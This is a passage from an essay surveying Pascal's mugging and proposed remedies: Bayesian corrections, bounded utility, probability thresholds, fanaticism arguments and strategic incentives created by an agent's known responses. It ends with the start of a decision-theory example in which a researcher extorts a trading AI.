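In Bostrom's example p₁ is 10⁻¹⁶, X is 10¹⁸ and c is 1, so Pascal should refuse if p₀ is at least 99 per cent of p₁. If the mugger raises the promise to 10³⁰, the two probabilities have to agree to within one part in 10¹⁴ for him to refuse.

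Yudkowsky thinks the two probabilities won't match closely enough for the outcomes to cancel. An infinite reward in one heaven may cancel an infinite reward in another, but finite rewards cancel only if their probabilities are equal. The mugger's words would have to be exactly as likely to come from someone who would do the opposite as from someone who would keep his word. A commenter on the 2007 post thought the words were some evidence for the mugger's claim, because people keep their word more often than chance. Another replied that this mugger had probably opened the conversation with an outrageous lie for profit.

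Hiller and Hasan defend the reply. They think the mugger succeeds by drawing attention to one remote possibility and not its counterparts. In their dialogue, a stranger asks Pascal to imagine someone who will give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss because he turned the mugger down. Pascal has no reason to think the possible rewards for refusing are worth less in total than those for paying. The same reasoning does not let him ignore every small chance. If he stands next to a man who may knock him out, the blow is extremely unlikely to land at any particular instant. But stepping away makes it less likely at every instant, and no opposite set of possibilities offsets that benefit.

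They add that a being with unlimited powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet, so the attempted mugging is evidence that the mugger lacks them. This is a good reason to lower p₁, but it doesn't make p₁ equal to p₀, because among beings with such powers who ask for a wallet, we would expect more to reward payment than refusal. And if wanting the wallet makes the powers 1,000 times less likely, the mugger can promise 1,000 times as much.

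An agent who thought the opposite, even slightly, would value refusing as highly as Pascal values paying, so an accomplice could charge her everything she owns to keep the mugger away. The reply therefore protects an agent only if she is exactly indifferent between paying and refusing. Hiller and Hasan think total ignorance about such beings justifies this indifference, while Yudkowsky thinks any evidence, however slight, rules it out.

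### Karnofsky's correction

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky treats the mugger's claim as a very noisy estimate and applies the standard Bayesian correction. He measures the value of actions in units that give his prior a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates that an action is worth X, but so roughly that the error also has a standard deviation of X. The estimate's share of the weight is then 1 ÷ (1 + X²), and the corrected value is

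X ÷ (X² + 1)

This peaks at a half when X is 1, and for large claims it is just under 1/X, so a claim of a million is worth about a millionth. Someone who took the claim literally, except for allowing a 99.99 per cent chance that it was worthless, would still value it at 100. Karnofsky likes the result because it agrees with his intuition that a stranger's threat to harm one person should worry him more than the same stranger's threat to harm a hundred.

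The formula depends on the error growing with the claim. If the error's standard deviation is a fixed s, the corrected value is X ÷ (1 + s²), which the mugger can make as large as he likes. If the standard deviation is Xᵏ, the corrected value for large X is roughly X¹⁻²ᵏ. This shrinks as X grows only if k is more than a half, so the error has to grow faster than the square root of the claim. That seems a fair assumption about a stranger in an alley, since he can name any figure regardless of the facts.

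The shape of the prior matters just as much. Karnofsky writes that the analysis extends to a log-normal prior, one in which the logarithm of an action's value follows a bell curve, but the extension can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the natural logarithm of the value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error in the logarithm also has a standard deviation of 1. The error is then still proportional to the claim. The corrected logarithm is half of ln X, with a variance of a half, so the expected value is

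e^(½ ln X + ¼) ≈ 1.28 × √X

| Claim | Normal prior, error equal to the claim | Normal prior, error fixed at 10 | Log-normal prior and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 9.9 | 41 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 9,901 | 1,284 |

The mugger wins in the last two columns. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that estimates need correcting but said that a log-normal distribution is also wrong for the mugger. Karnofsky replied that he found normal and log-normal distributions more reasonable for such cases than Ord did, and that most of his arguments did not depend on them.

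*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013) argues that Karnofsky's prior practically rules out large effects. Under a normal distribution, the probability density ten standard deviations from the mean is about 10⁻²² times the density at the mean, and a result at least seven standard deviations above the mean has a probability of less than one in a hundred billion. Against such low probabilities, the post cites Carl Shulman's point that vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charity in rich ones.

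The post proposes testing such priors with an imaginary coin that always lands heads if the enormous claim is true and is otherwise fair. Most people would begin to doubt that the coin is fair after a few dozen heads in a row. With Karnofsky's prior, it would take 73 heads to make a value of 10 as likely as a value of 0, and about 720,000 heads to do the same for a value of 1,000. An agent with a 1/X leverage penalty would need only about ten heads to overcome the penalty on a claim of 1,000. Yudkowsky's complaint about the Muggle therefore applies even more strongly to Karnofsky's agent.

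Karnofsky has suggested a more general test, which a prior passes if the probability of an effect of at least X falls faster than X rises. A bell curve passes easily, but much less extreme priors also pass. In one of the post's examples, the probability that a million dollars can save at least X lives is (10/X)^1.5. An effect of at least 1,000 lives then has a prior of one in a thousand, and an effect of at least 100,000 has a prior of one in a million. The claim that is 100 times larger is 1,000 times less likely, so with no evidence the smaller one is the better bet. However, the larger claim would need evidence only ten times stronger to make up the difference. An agent with a prior like this can refuse a mugger who offers only his word and still respond to good evidence.

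### Planning for one's own mistakes

Even an agent with a sensible prior may misjudge such small probabilities. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), Pascal's friend Arnauld suggests that Pascal decide today how to treat the muggers he may meet tomorrow, allowing for the errors he is likely to make.

In their first model, half of all muggers look honest enough to deserve a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ and half deserve only 10⁻²⁰. Pascal can't tell them apart, so his estimate is equally likely to be high or low for either type. Whatever he estimates, the correct average is

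½ × 10⁻¹⁶ + ½ × 10⁻²⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁷

Each mugger asks Pascal to estimate the probability that he will keep his promise, then promises 1.5 divided by that estimate, so handing over the wallet seems to have an expected payoff of 1.5. If Pascal's estimate is 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10¹⁶, but the actual expected payoff is 0.75, so Pascal should plan to refuse. If his estimate is 10⁻²⁰, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10²⁰ and the actual expected payoff is 7,500, so Pascal should plan to accept. He should therefore plan to refuse the muggers who seem more honest and pay those who seem less honest.

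Pascal objects that if he knows his estimates are worthless, he should ignore them and assign every mugger the average probability, 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Arnauld agrees, but points out that real estimates have some value and that Pascal may also misjudge how much. Neither plan would have saved the wallet in Bostrom's original story, because the mugger promised 10¹⁸, which still has an expected value of 50 at the average probability.

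The second model uses base-10 log odds. For probabilities this small, these practically equal the exponent, so 10⁻¹⁶ has log odds of −16. Before meeting a mugger, Pascal thinks the log odds he ought to assign follow a normal distribution with mean −16 and standard deviation 2. His estimate of them has an error with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. According to Russell's draft, an estimate of 10⁻¹² should then be reduced by a factor of 225, enough for Pascal to refuse a mugger who offered a hundredfold return.

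Direct calculation gives a different answer. The prior has a variance of 4 and the error a variance of 9, so the estimate gets 4/13 of the weight. The correct log odds, given an estimate of −12, have a mean of

−16 + 4/13 × 4 ≈ −14.77

and a variance of 36/13, or about 2.77. Pascal needs the average of the probabilities themselves, not of their logarithms. If an exponent is normal with mean m and variance v, the average of 10 raised to that exponent is 10^(m + v × ln 10 ÷ 2), which here is

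10^(−14.77 + 3.19) ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻¹²

Pascal should therefore raise his estimate 2.6-fold and accept the hundredfold offer. The draft's other examples change in the same direction:

| Pascal's estimate | Correct average probability | Correction | Correction in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | Down 9-fold | Down 5,000-fold |
| 10⁻¹² | 2.6 × 10⁻¹² | Up 2.6-fold | Down 225-fold |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | Up 900,000-fold | Up 1,500-fold |

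Using 13/36 for the variance instead of 36/13 reproduces the draft's figures. With the correct variance, Pascal should raise any probability estimate below about 4 × 10⁻¹², which will include roughly nine in ten of his estimates. He should raise an estimate of 10⁻¹⁶ about 1,500-fold, so the original mugger's offer is worth about 150,000 to him instead of 100.

Arnauld had expected the opposite. He argues that errors that are symmetrical in log odds make people overestimate small probabilities on average, because a step up adds more probability than an equal step down removes. For example, the average of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵. That is true of the estimates Pascal might make for a given mugger. But Pascal has only his estimate and needs the average probability over all the muggers for whom he might have made it, and the same asymmetry raises that average. Given an estimate of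 10⁻¹², half of the average comes from the possibility that the right probability is above 4 × 10⁻⁹, which has only about a one in 16,000 chance of being true.

Arnauld's discount would be right if Pascal were surer about muggers in general. If the correct log odds varied with a standard deviation of half a unit instead of two, he should divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by about 4,000. A consistent tendency to overestimate would also justify a discount, but symmetrical errors alone don't.

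The recalculation makes the advice to pay the shadiest muggers more extreme. If Pascal estimates 10⁻²⁰, he should accept even an offer that seems to be worth a thousandth of his wallet, because it is really worth about 900 wallets. This mugger is still less likely to pay than one who seems honest. The correct average probability is 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ for an estimate of 10⁻²⁰ and 2.6 × 10⁻¹² for an estimate of 10⁻¹². If both muggers promised 10¹³ days, Pascal should pay only the more honest-looking one. The advice favours the shadiest muggers because each mugger sets his promise by Pascal's uncorrected estimate, promising more when the estimate is lower.

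Russell distinguishes the mugger from the more ordinary case of a donor choosing between mosquito nets and a speculative project that would help far more people if it worked. Nobody adjusts the project's payoff to suit the donor's probability, so she may be able to settle the choice by applying a discount for her own errors. But a mugger who knows the discount can cancel it by multiplying the payoff he promises by the same factor.

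## Decision rules that limit the mugger's power

Most of the corrections in the last section left Pascal with some probability that the mugger would keep his promise, and the mugger could offset a low probability by promising more. Pascal can instead keep his probabilities and change how he values outcomes or how he chooses between gambles. Several such rules let him keep his wallet, but each makes him give up some other principle that is hard to deny.

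These rules reject fanaticism. *Expected Value Fanaticism* (Kosonen, 2025) defines fanaticism as the claim that for any probability p above zero and any finite amount of value u, there is some amount U so large that a chance p of U, and otherwise nothing, is better than u for certain. An expected-value maximiser whose scale of value has no upper limit is a fanatic. For example, she would let one person die for a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ others, since that saves ten lives on average.

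### The devil's offers

Kosonen retells a story in which the devil visits someone with a year to live. He offers to replace that year with a 0.999 probability of ten happy years, and otherwise immediate death. She accepts. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and she accepts again. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts her chance of getting them by 0.1 per cent. If she stops after ten trades, she has a 99 per cent chance of ten billion years. After 50,000 trades, her chance of living past today is less than one in 10²¹.

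Each trade looks good, so anyone who thinks she ended up worse off than she began must either reject one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements is an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas, who devised the story, show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021) that every theory of how to value gambles is at least one of reckless (here meaning fanatical), timid or non-transitive. A timid theory allows an agent to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

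### A ceiling on value

An agent with bounded utility is timid. She maximises expected utility, where utility rises with value but never passes a ceiling. For example, X happy days might have a utility of

X ÷ (X + B)

which approaches 1 as X grows and reaches a half when X equals B. Suppose B is 10¹⁵. If she starts from zero, one day is worth about 10⁻¹⁵, so a promise that she believes with probability 10⁻¹⁶ is never worth more than a tenth of a day. This is hardly an exotic repair, since Kosonen notes that the standard axioms for expected utility typically require utility to be bounded.

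The mugger now has to make himself more believable, because naming a bigger number no longer helps. If he can raise the probability she assigns to his promise to 10⁻¹⁴, a large enough promise is worth nearly ten days to her and he gets the wallet. A lower ceiling would stop him, but her choices become strange near the ceiling, and she would get there sooner. If she is sure of 10¹⁸ days, her utility is 0.999. She will then refuse any gamble with more than a one in 1,000 chance of leaving her with nothing, even if it would otherwise multiply her days by a googol.

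To resist threats as well as promises, she also needs a lower bound on her utility, and near that bound she will risk far more harm for a small chance of avoiding it all. Suppose the scale for suffering mirrors the one for happiness. She would then choose a 99.8 per cent chance of a larger amount of suffering, however large, and a 0.2 per cent chance of none over 10¹⁸ days of suffering for certain.

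A ceiling also makes her choices depend on things she cannot affect. If her scale covers all the happiness in the world, what matters is how much there is already. Suppose the world contains b happy days whatever she does. Losing one day then costs her about B ÷ (b + B)², and the distance left to the ceiling is B ÷ (b + B). The most that any promise can be worth to her, measured in days, is therefore about p × (b + B):

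| Happy days the world already contains | Most a promise can be worth, in days, if p = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.2 |
| 10¹⁶ | 1.1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 100 |

In the last row, she is as easy to rob as Bostrom's Pascal. When her utility is near its ceiling, the promise adds less to it, but the contents of her wallet matter even less. A mugger could therefore first persuade her, perhaps with sound evidence, that distant galaxies are full of happy creatures.

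Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, finds this kind of dependence absurd, adapting an old objection from population ethics that nobody should need to study ancient Egypt to decide what to do today. A utility function of 1 − e^(−X/B) avoids the problem, because it makes a promise worth at most p × B days whatever the world contains. But this function has no lower bound and falls ever more steeply as outcomes get worse. To make this agent give up something worth a day, a mugger would need to threaten only 2.4 × 10¹⁵ days of suffering, compared with 10¹⁶ for an ordinary expected-value maximiser.

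### A threshold for probability

Another rule treats very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Bradley Monton defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). *Some thoughts on fanaticism* traces it to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714 as a solution to the St. Petersburg game, in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads and pays $2ⁿ if that takes n flips. Each possible number of flips adds a dollar to the expected payoff (1/2 × 2, then 1/4 × 4, and so on), so the total is infinite. A player who ignores probabilities of one in a million or less counts only the first 19 possibilities and values the game at $19. She also ignores Pascal's mugger, however much he promises.

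Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* gives another reason for the rule, that evidence rarely establishes what such small probabilities are. But not knowing a probability is a poor reason to set it to zero. The average of the probabilities Pascal thinks possible is still above zero, so a mugger can promise a reward large enough that paying him maximises expected value.

The threshold also makes the agent ignore real dangers. An asteroid more than ten kilometres wide hits the Earth about once every 150 million years, so the chance of an impact in the next century is roughly seven in ten million. An agent with a threshold of one in a million would spend nothing to prevent it. The threshold also gives her no protection against claims whose probability is above it. If a mugger can raise the probability she assigns to his claim from just below one in a million to just above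 it, he can name any payoff he likes and she will count it in full.

The simplest version of the rule also fails in ordinary cases. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a game that pays K dollars, where K is a random whole number between −1 and a large number N. If N is two million, the player gets about a million dollars on average and can lose at most one dollar. Yet each outcome has a probability below one in a million, so the rule ignores them all. A better version ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at each end, up to a fixed total probability. This version handles Pruss's game and also stops a seller from hiding a 1 per cent risk of ruin by describing it as 10,000 different accidents, because all the ruinous outcomes are grouped at the bottom of the ranking.

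### Splitting a risk into separate bets

Lining up the outcomes does not help if the adversary splits the risk into separate bets. Suppose he pays the agent $1 to accept a one in a million chance of losing $10 million, which would ruin her. The bet costs her $9 on average, but she ignores the risk and takes the dollar. If he offers 10,000 such bets, her chance of ruin is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000 ≈ 1%

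and after a million bets it is 63 per cent. Lowering the threshold only means that he has to offer more bets.

She can avoid this by applying the threshold to whole plans. A plan to accept 10,000 bets carries a 1 per cent risk, which is above her threshold, so she refuses. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* takes a similar view of seatbelts, which make little difference on any one trip but reduce the overall risk. She can still ignore Pascal's mugger when she judges whole plans, because even 10,000 muggers with separate chances of 10⁻¹⁶ have a combined chance of only 10⁻¹².

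But the agent has to know her whole plan. The adversary can offer the bets one at a time without saying how many will follow. After she has survived 9,999 bets, the next adds a risk of only one in a million, so she can resist it only by sticking to a policy she adopted before the first bet. He can also offer one bet each to 10,000 people. If any losing bet would poison the reservoir they share, together they face a 1 per cent risk, although no one's own plan carries a risk of more than one in a million.

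When she judges whole plans, it also matters when she learns things. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that a light will turn green. If it does, a seller will offer her a one in 10,000 chance of $10 billion for $100. Before she sees the light, her chance of winning is one in ten million, so she ignores it and plans not to buy. She would pay a few cents to stop herself from buying later. Once the light is green, the ticket is worth $1 million to her on average, so she must either break her plan or turn down a bargain. An adversary who controls the order of her evidence can therefore decide whether a probability is above or below her threshold when she chooses. Kosonen lists vulnerability to money pumps, series of trades that leave an agent poorer for nothing, among the problems for alternatives to fanaticism.

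A threshold also fails to stop an adversary who offers small changes to large probabilities. Suppose a fundraiser tells an agent that humanity already has an even chance of a future with 10¹⁸ happy days in it, and that handing over her wallet would raise that chance by 10⁻¹⁶. No outcome is improbable enough for the threshold to exclude, so she calculates the expected gain as usual and gets 100 happy days.

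She could refuse if she also ignored very small differences in probability, but then her preferences would be non-transitive. Suppose she will draw one of a million tickets, each with a prize written on it. A trader offers to add $1 to every prize except one, which he will cut by $999,999. She ignores the one-in-a-million chance of drawing that ticket, so she pays a cent for the trade. He repeats the offer with a different ticket each time. After a million trades, the gains and losses on each ticket cancel out, and she has paid $10,000 to end up with the same prizes she started with.

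### Outlandish outcomes

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek thinks a probability threshold picks out the wrong outcomes to ignore. He compares two offers made in exchange for his pocket change. In Mugger, a shifty man promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In Moonshot, a warlord who is withholding medicine that would save millions of children promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would refuse the first offer and accept the second, even if they had the same expected value. An expected-value maximiser would accept both, and someone who ignores small probabilities may refuse both.

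He suggests the difference is that snow in Los Angeles fits his understanding of the world and interdimensional magic doesn't. Ten heads in a row are improbable too, but seeing them wouldn't require anyone to revise the laws of physics. His first version of the rule lets an agent ignore an outcome if it would force a big enough change in her understanding of the world, especially of the laws of nature.

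That version fails when she is unsure which theory is right. Suppose she considers two theories of quantum gravity equally likely, and a device in her garage would destroy the world if the first were true. On the second theory, the disaster is very far-fetched. If she averages how far-fetched it is on each theory, the result may be high enough for her to ignore the disaster, even though she gives it a 50 per cent chance. Kaczmarek also constructs a case with three theories in which averaging lets her treat an event as certain when the only theory that favours it has a probability of 2 per cent.

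His final version therefore brings back probability. An outcome is outlandish if it happens only in theories that together have a tiny share of the agent's confidence. She may ignore such outcomes when she chooses, but she doesn't have to set their probability to zero, so she can still learn. If she saw the sky tear open, she would use Bayes' rule to raise her probability for magic, and magical outcomes might stop being outlandish, which could never happen to Yudkowsky's Muggle.

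Kaczmarek admits that ordinary lies still work. For example, the warlord may dump the medicine in the sea whether or not it snows. The rule stops the mugger from making up for an implausible lie by telling a bigger one. Once his promise exceeds what one person can realistically do, his target may treat it as worthless. Smaller promises can still work. If he could plausibly save ten million lives and she gives him a one in a million chance of doing it, his offer is worth ten lives to her.

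The rule also gives the mugger a reason to make large promises sound scientific. Kaczmarek himself remarks on how wild serious physics has become, and the rule may not apply to a promise based on a respectable theory, though it would apply to one based on magic.

Merely permitting the agent to ignore outlandish outcomes creates a further difficulty. Suppose she must choose between two equally unlikely outlandish bets, one paying twice as much as the other. She may ignore the larger prize but count the smaller one, and so choose the worse bet. Kaczmarek notes that the problem disappears if she has to ignore both, but he is reluctant to forbid people from betting on outlandish outcomes. He also mentions a similar proposal by Martin Smith that, as he reads it, would allow her to ignore the snow in Moonshot as well.

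Kosonen describes a related rule, under which an agent sets aside whatever it knows to be false and then maximises expected utility. Pascal keeps his wallet under this rule if he knows that the mugger is lying. But an agent that treats too many of its beliefs as knowledge is easy to fool, like the observer who became certain that a white wall under a red light was red.

### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

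Wilkinson would rather accept fanaticism than any of these consequences. In his main example, a donor can either spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one life, or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, which has a minuscule chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Most people find it outrageous to choose the research. Wilkinson replies that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a one in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was one in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent risk of a catastrophic loss.

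He then argues from principles that seem safer than those intuitions. One is that multiplying every payoff by the same number shouldn't change which option is better. The agent with a ceiling violates this principle, because she prefers a 90 per cent chance of two days to one day for certain, but prefers 10¹⁸ days for certain to a 90 per cent chance of twice as many. An agent with a threshold can satisfy the principle, but only by treating nearly identical probabilities very differently. She prefers a penny with a probability just above one in a million to any fortune with a probability just below it.

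His stronger argument uses stochastic dominance. This principle says that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Kosonen gives a simple version. Suppose a draw from 100 tickets decides what happens. The safe option creates one happy life whichever ticket comes up, and the risky one creates 99 lives on tickets 1 and 2 and none otherwise. The same draw also decides how many happy lives there will be on a distant planet, which the agent can't affect:

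| Ticket | Lives on the planet | Total with the safe option | Total with the risky option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 | 1 | 99 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 100 | 98 | 99 | 98 |

Both options give every total from 1 to 99 at least a 1 per cent chance. The remaining 1 per cent goes to a total of 1 under the safe option and a total of 99 under the risky one, so the risky option is better by stochastic dominance. Under a principle called separability, the planet is irrelevant to her choice. If that principle holds, the risky option must also be better without the planet. The same construction works for any chance of winning, however small, if there are enough tickets and the prize is large enough. To reject fanaticism, she must therefore give up stochastic dominance or separability.

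In Wilkinson's version, the agent is very unsure how much value there is elsewhere, and this background value has nothing to do with the gamble. If the safe option is worth v and the risky one wins with probability ε, it is enough for her uncertainty to follow a Cauchy distribution (a bell-like curve with very heavy tails) with a scale of at least v/ε.

He adds what he calls the Indology objection. Suppose a non-fanatic accepts stochastic dominance, and all her uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley, which years of research would resolve. She prefers the risky option now, but she knows that whatever she discovers, she will then think the risky option no better than the safe one. Someone selling the risky option should therefore keep her from doing the research, even though nothing she could learn from it bears on either option.

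### Infinite gambles

The principles behind these arguments cause problems when a gamble has infinitely many possible outcomes. Suppose a St. Petersburg game creates 2ⁿ happy lives if a dime first lands heads on flip n, and a docked game creates one life fewer in every outcome. The full game is better by stochastic dominance. If Earth and the distant planet both play the full game with the same dime, they create 2 × 2ⁿ lives in total.

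A penny toss now decides which planet gets one life and which gets 2 × 2ⁿ − 1. The total is again 2 × 2ⁿ, but each planet on its own has a half chance of 1 life, a quarter chance of 3, an eighth chance of 7 and so on, which is the docked game. By stochastic dominance, two docked games are therefore as good as two full ones, but by separability they are worse, so the two principles contradict each other.

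A fanatic can reply that the argument with 100 tickets needs separability only for finitely many outcomes. Kosonen answers that any reason to believe the finite version seems to support the general one too. The fanatic could also apply separability only when the distant events are independent of the agent's own gamble. The dime links the two planets, so the restricted principle doesn't apply to them and the contradiction doesn't arise. The restricted principle still leads to fanaticism, but it needs its own justification, and avoiding a contradiction may be a weak one.

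Infinite gambles also let an adversary take money from a fanatic. Suppose she owns a ticket for a game that pays 2ⁿ + 1. She values an ordinary St. Petersburg game above any finite prize, so whatever she learns her ticket has won, she will pay $100 to swap it for a new game that pays only 2ⁿ. She foresees this and pays $50 beforehand to rule out the swap, although she could have kept her ticket for free by declining both offers. Good's theorem doesn't apply, because the expected values it would compare are infinite. The adversary doesn't need a real St. Petersburg game, because his offer has infinite expected value even if she thinks there is only a 10⁻¹⁶ chance that he can run one.

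An agent with bounded utility avoids this trap, because no gamble is worth more to her than every one of its possible outcomes. That is a strong reason to bound utility, if infinite cases are a fair test of rules for finite ones. Kosonen leaves open whether they are and considers the debate inconclusive.

She also describes a much weaker rule, which requires only that an agent respect stochastic dominance. This seems to let Pascal keep his wallet, but Wilkinson's result about uncertainty limits how far it helps. Suppose paying the mugger means giving up one happy day for a 10⁻¹⁶ probability of 10¹⁸ happy days. Paying is then the dominant option if Pascal's uncertainty about how much happiness there is follows a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 10¹⁶ happy days, or about 400 billion human lifetimes. Someone who cares about happiness wherever it occurs, and has no idea whether other galaxies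 are inhabited, could easily be that uncertain. If his uncertainty also has heavy enough tails, even this weaker rule requires him to pay.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) concludes from the same puzzles that people may stop using formal decision theory when the values become huge, since they managed without it for most of history. Pascal can then refuse without finding a flaw in the mugger's arithmetic. But he still has to judge when a value is too huge for the theory, and a mugger who knows this can make promises just small enough to seem calculable.

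## How an agent's known responses shape the evidence it is offered

The decision rules in the last section determine what an agent does once a mugger has approached her, but they also affect whether he approaches her, because he has little reason to make an offer or a threat that he expects her to ignore. Good's theorem, that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision, assumes that looking at the evidence doesn't change the facts. This assumption fails when people produce the evidence because of how they expect her to react.

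### Threats that never arrive

The economist Thomas Schelling points out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a threat is useless if the threatener can't communicate it. A parent can't threaten a child who is crying too loudly to hear. A witness in custody is hard to intimidate because nobody can tell him what to say.

Schelling takes another example from Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*. Angelo plans to execute a prisoner and has no reason to torture him. When the prisoner's sister comes to plead for his life, Angelo finds her attractive and threatens to torture her brother unless she submits to him. She would have been better off if Angelo had never found out who she was.

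Being known as someone who pays can be just as harmful. Schelling describes motorists in a New York suburb who carried a club's membership cards. A member stopped by a policeman could show his card, as a sign that he would keep quiet, and pay a bribe. This suited members because they chose when to show the card. If the police could have recognised them on the road, they could have stopped them more often to collect bribes.

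Being unable to receive a threat protects the target only if the threatener knows the target can't receive it. Otherwise he may make the threat, get no response and carry it out, which hurts them both. Schelling therefore advises soldiers facing a riot to avoid eye contact and show no reaction to jeers. The secret ballot protects voters in a similar way. A voter can't prove how he voted, so anyone who might intimidate him knows there would be no way to check whether he obeyed.

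Game theorists have long noted that giving one player more information can lower her payoff. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects that the comparison is between two different games, and proves that a player cannot be worse off in equilibrium if only her own information improves. Hearing a threat hurts the target because the threatener knows that she can hear it. If he would make the same threat either way, she could ignore it and be no worse off than if she had not heard it.

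### The arriving liars

Offers attract adversaries too. Suppose 300 strangers a year each ask an agent for 1 and promise to return 5. One in three is honest, and the rest keep the money. Each payment brings back 1.67 on average, so she pays everyone and ends the year 200 ahead. When word gets round that she pays, more liars come:

| Honest strangers | Liars | Average return on a payment of 1 | Her gain if she pays everyone |
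|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 1.67 | +200 |
| 100 | 300 | 1.25 | +100 |
| 100 | 400 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.50 | −500 |

Liars have a reason to keep coming as long as she pays, and once only one stranger in five is honest, she no longer gains by paying. The honest offers are worth as much as before, but an offer is now weaker evidence that the stranger is honest. If she keeps track of the proportion of strangers who are honest, she can stop paying before she loses anything. If she still believes that one in three is honest when 900 liars come, she expects to gain 667 but loses 500.

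She can keep part of the original gain by committing to pay less often. Suppose the first 200 liars come whatever she does, but each extra one spends 0.2 in time and effort to reach her. If she picks strangers at random and pays just under one in five, an extra liar loses by coming, and she gains almost 40 a year. But she also turns away four-fifths of the honest strangers, even though each payment would be worth 1.67 on average. If she paid more often to capture that value, the extra liars would return.

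Frankel and Kartik find the same pattern in data that people manipulate, such as the web pages that a search engine ranks. In their illustration, a naive designer gives the data a weight of 1, which was right before anyone responded to the ranking. If she keeps re-estimating the weight as websites adapt, she may settle at 0.7. But she would do better to commit to about 0.6, because websites manipulate their pages less when the pages count for less. The data then become reliable enough to justify a weight of 0.75, but she has to keep the weight at 0.6 to maintain that reliability.

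The benefit of commitment can be modest. In the simplest version of their model that fits these weights, true quality has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to skill at manipulation. The average squared error is 1 if she ignores the data, 0.87 at a weight of 1, 0.30 at 0.7 and 0.27 at 0.6, so most of the improvement comes from allowing for manipulation at all.

### Promises without a limit

The agent stopped gaining from promises of 5 once only one stranger in five was honest. If the strangers promise R instead, she gains until only one in R is honest. A mugger can make R as large as he likes, but the number of liars is limited.

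Suppose Pascal gives a lone mugger a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, and then eight billion people come to his door with the same story. If at most one of them could be genuine, the probability for each falls only to about 1.25 × 10⁻²⁶. A promise of 10²⁸ happy days then has an expected value of about 125 happy days, and the mugger gives up nothing by making it.

A comment on the forum post *Desiderata for an Adversarial Prior* suggests that the probability an agent gives to winning a bet worth X should fall at least as fast as 1/X. An unlimited supply of liars would justify this, because more of them would make false promises until the agent expected to gain nothing by accepting a promise of any size. But for a promise of 10²⁸, this would require about 10²⁸ liars for every honest stranger. If there are fewer liars than that, the agent needs another reason to make the probability so low.

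### Donors who reward hidden details

A donor's decision rule can give even a well-meaning charity a reason to withhold evidence. In his 2011 article for GiveWell, Karnofsky considers donors who choose the charity with the highest explicit estimate, however rough. A charity raises the most from these donors by announcing that it works on the most valuable kind of programme and publishing nothing that might show it achieving less than the theoretical estimate for that kind of work.

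He quotes an argument for a charity that treats parasitic worms. The charity spent about 74 per cent of its money on treatment programmes, at an estimated $3.40 for each year of healthy life saved. Even if it wasted the rest, the cost would be 3.40 ÷ 0.74, or about $4.60, which was still very good. The conclusion was that donors could recommend the charity without first getting answers about its advocacy work. A charity gains nothing by answering donors who reason like this. If they assumed the worst about missing details, as Milgrom's buyer does, the charity would have a reason to publish those details.

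Discounting rough estimates gives people more reason to provide good evidence. Karnofsky compares a new restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with an older one that has 200 averaging 4.75. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate handled such cases by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, then 3.66. Its formula would give the new restaurant 3.97 and the older one 4.70. Discounting also makes cheating harder. If restaurants were ranked by raw averages, one with no reviews could overtake the older one with a single fake five-star review, but under the formula it would need 35. The formula also puts excellent newcomers at a disadvantage, because their first true reviews count for little.

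GiveWell describes a similar problem with "leverage", the claim that one donor's gift brings in other people's money. Suppose a charity asks 50 million people for $1 each, on condition that all the others give too. It could tell each donor that her dollar was responsible for $50 million. Together, the donors would then be credited with $2.5 quadrillion. If donors take such claims literally, a large funder who already plans to give can draw their money to the programme he prefers by making his gift conditional on theirs.

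### Committing to refuse

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a researcher who can read the source code of a stock-trading AI and predict perfectly what it will do. He has written a computer virus that would cost him and the AI at least $150 million each. After he releases it, the AI has a day to stop it by paying him $100 million. He will release it only if he is quite sure that the AI will pay.

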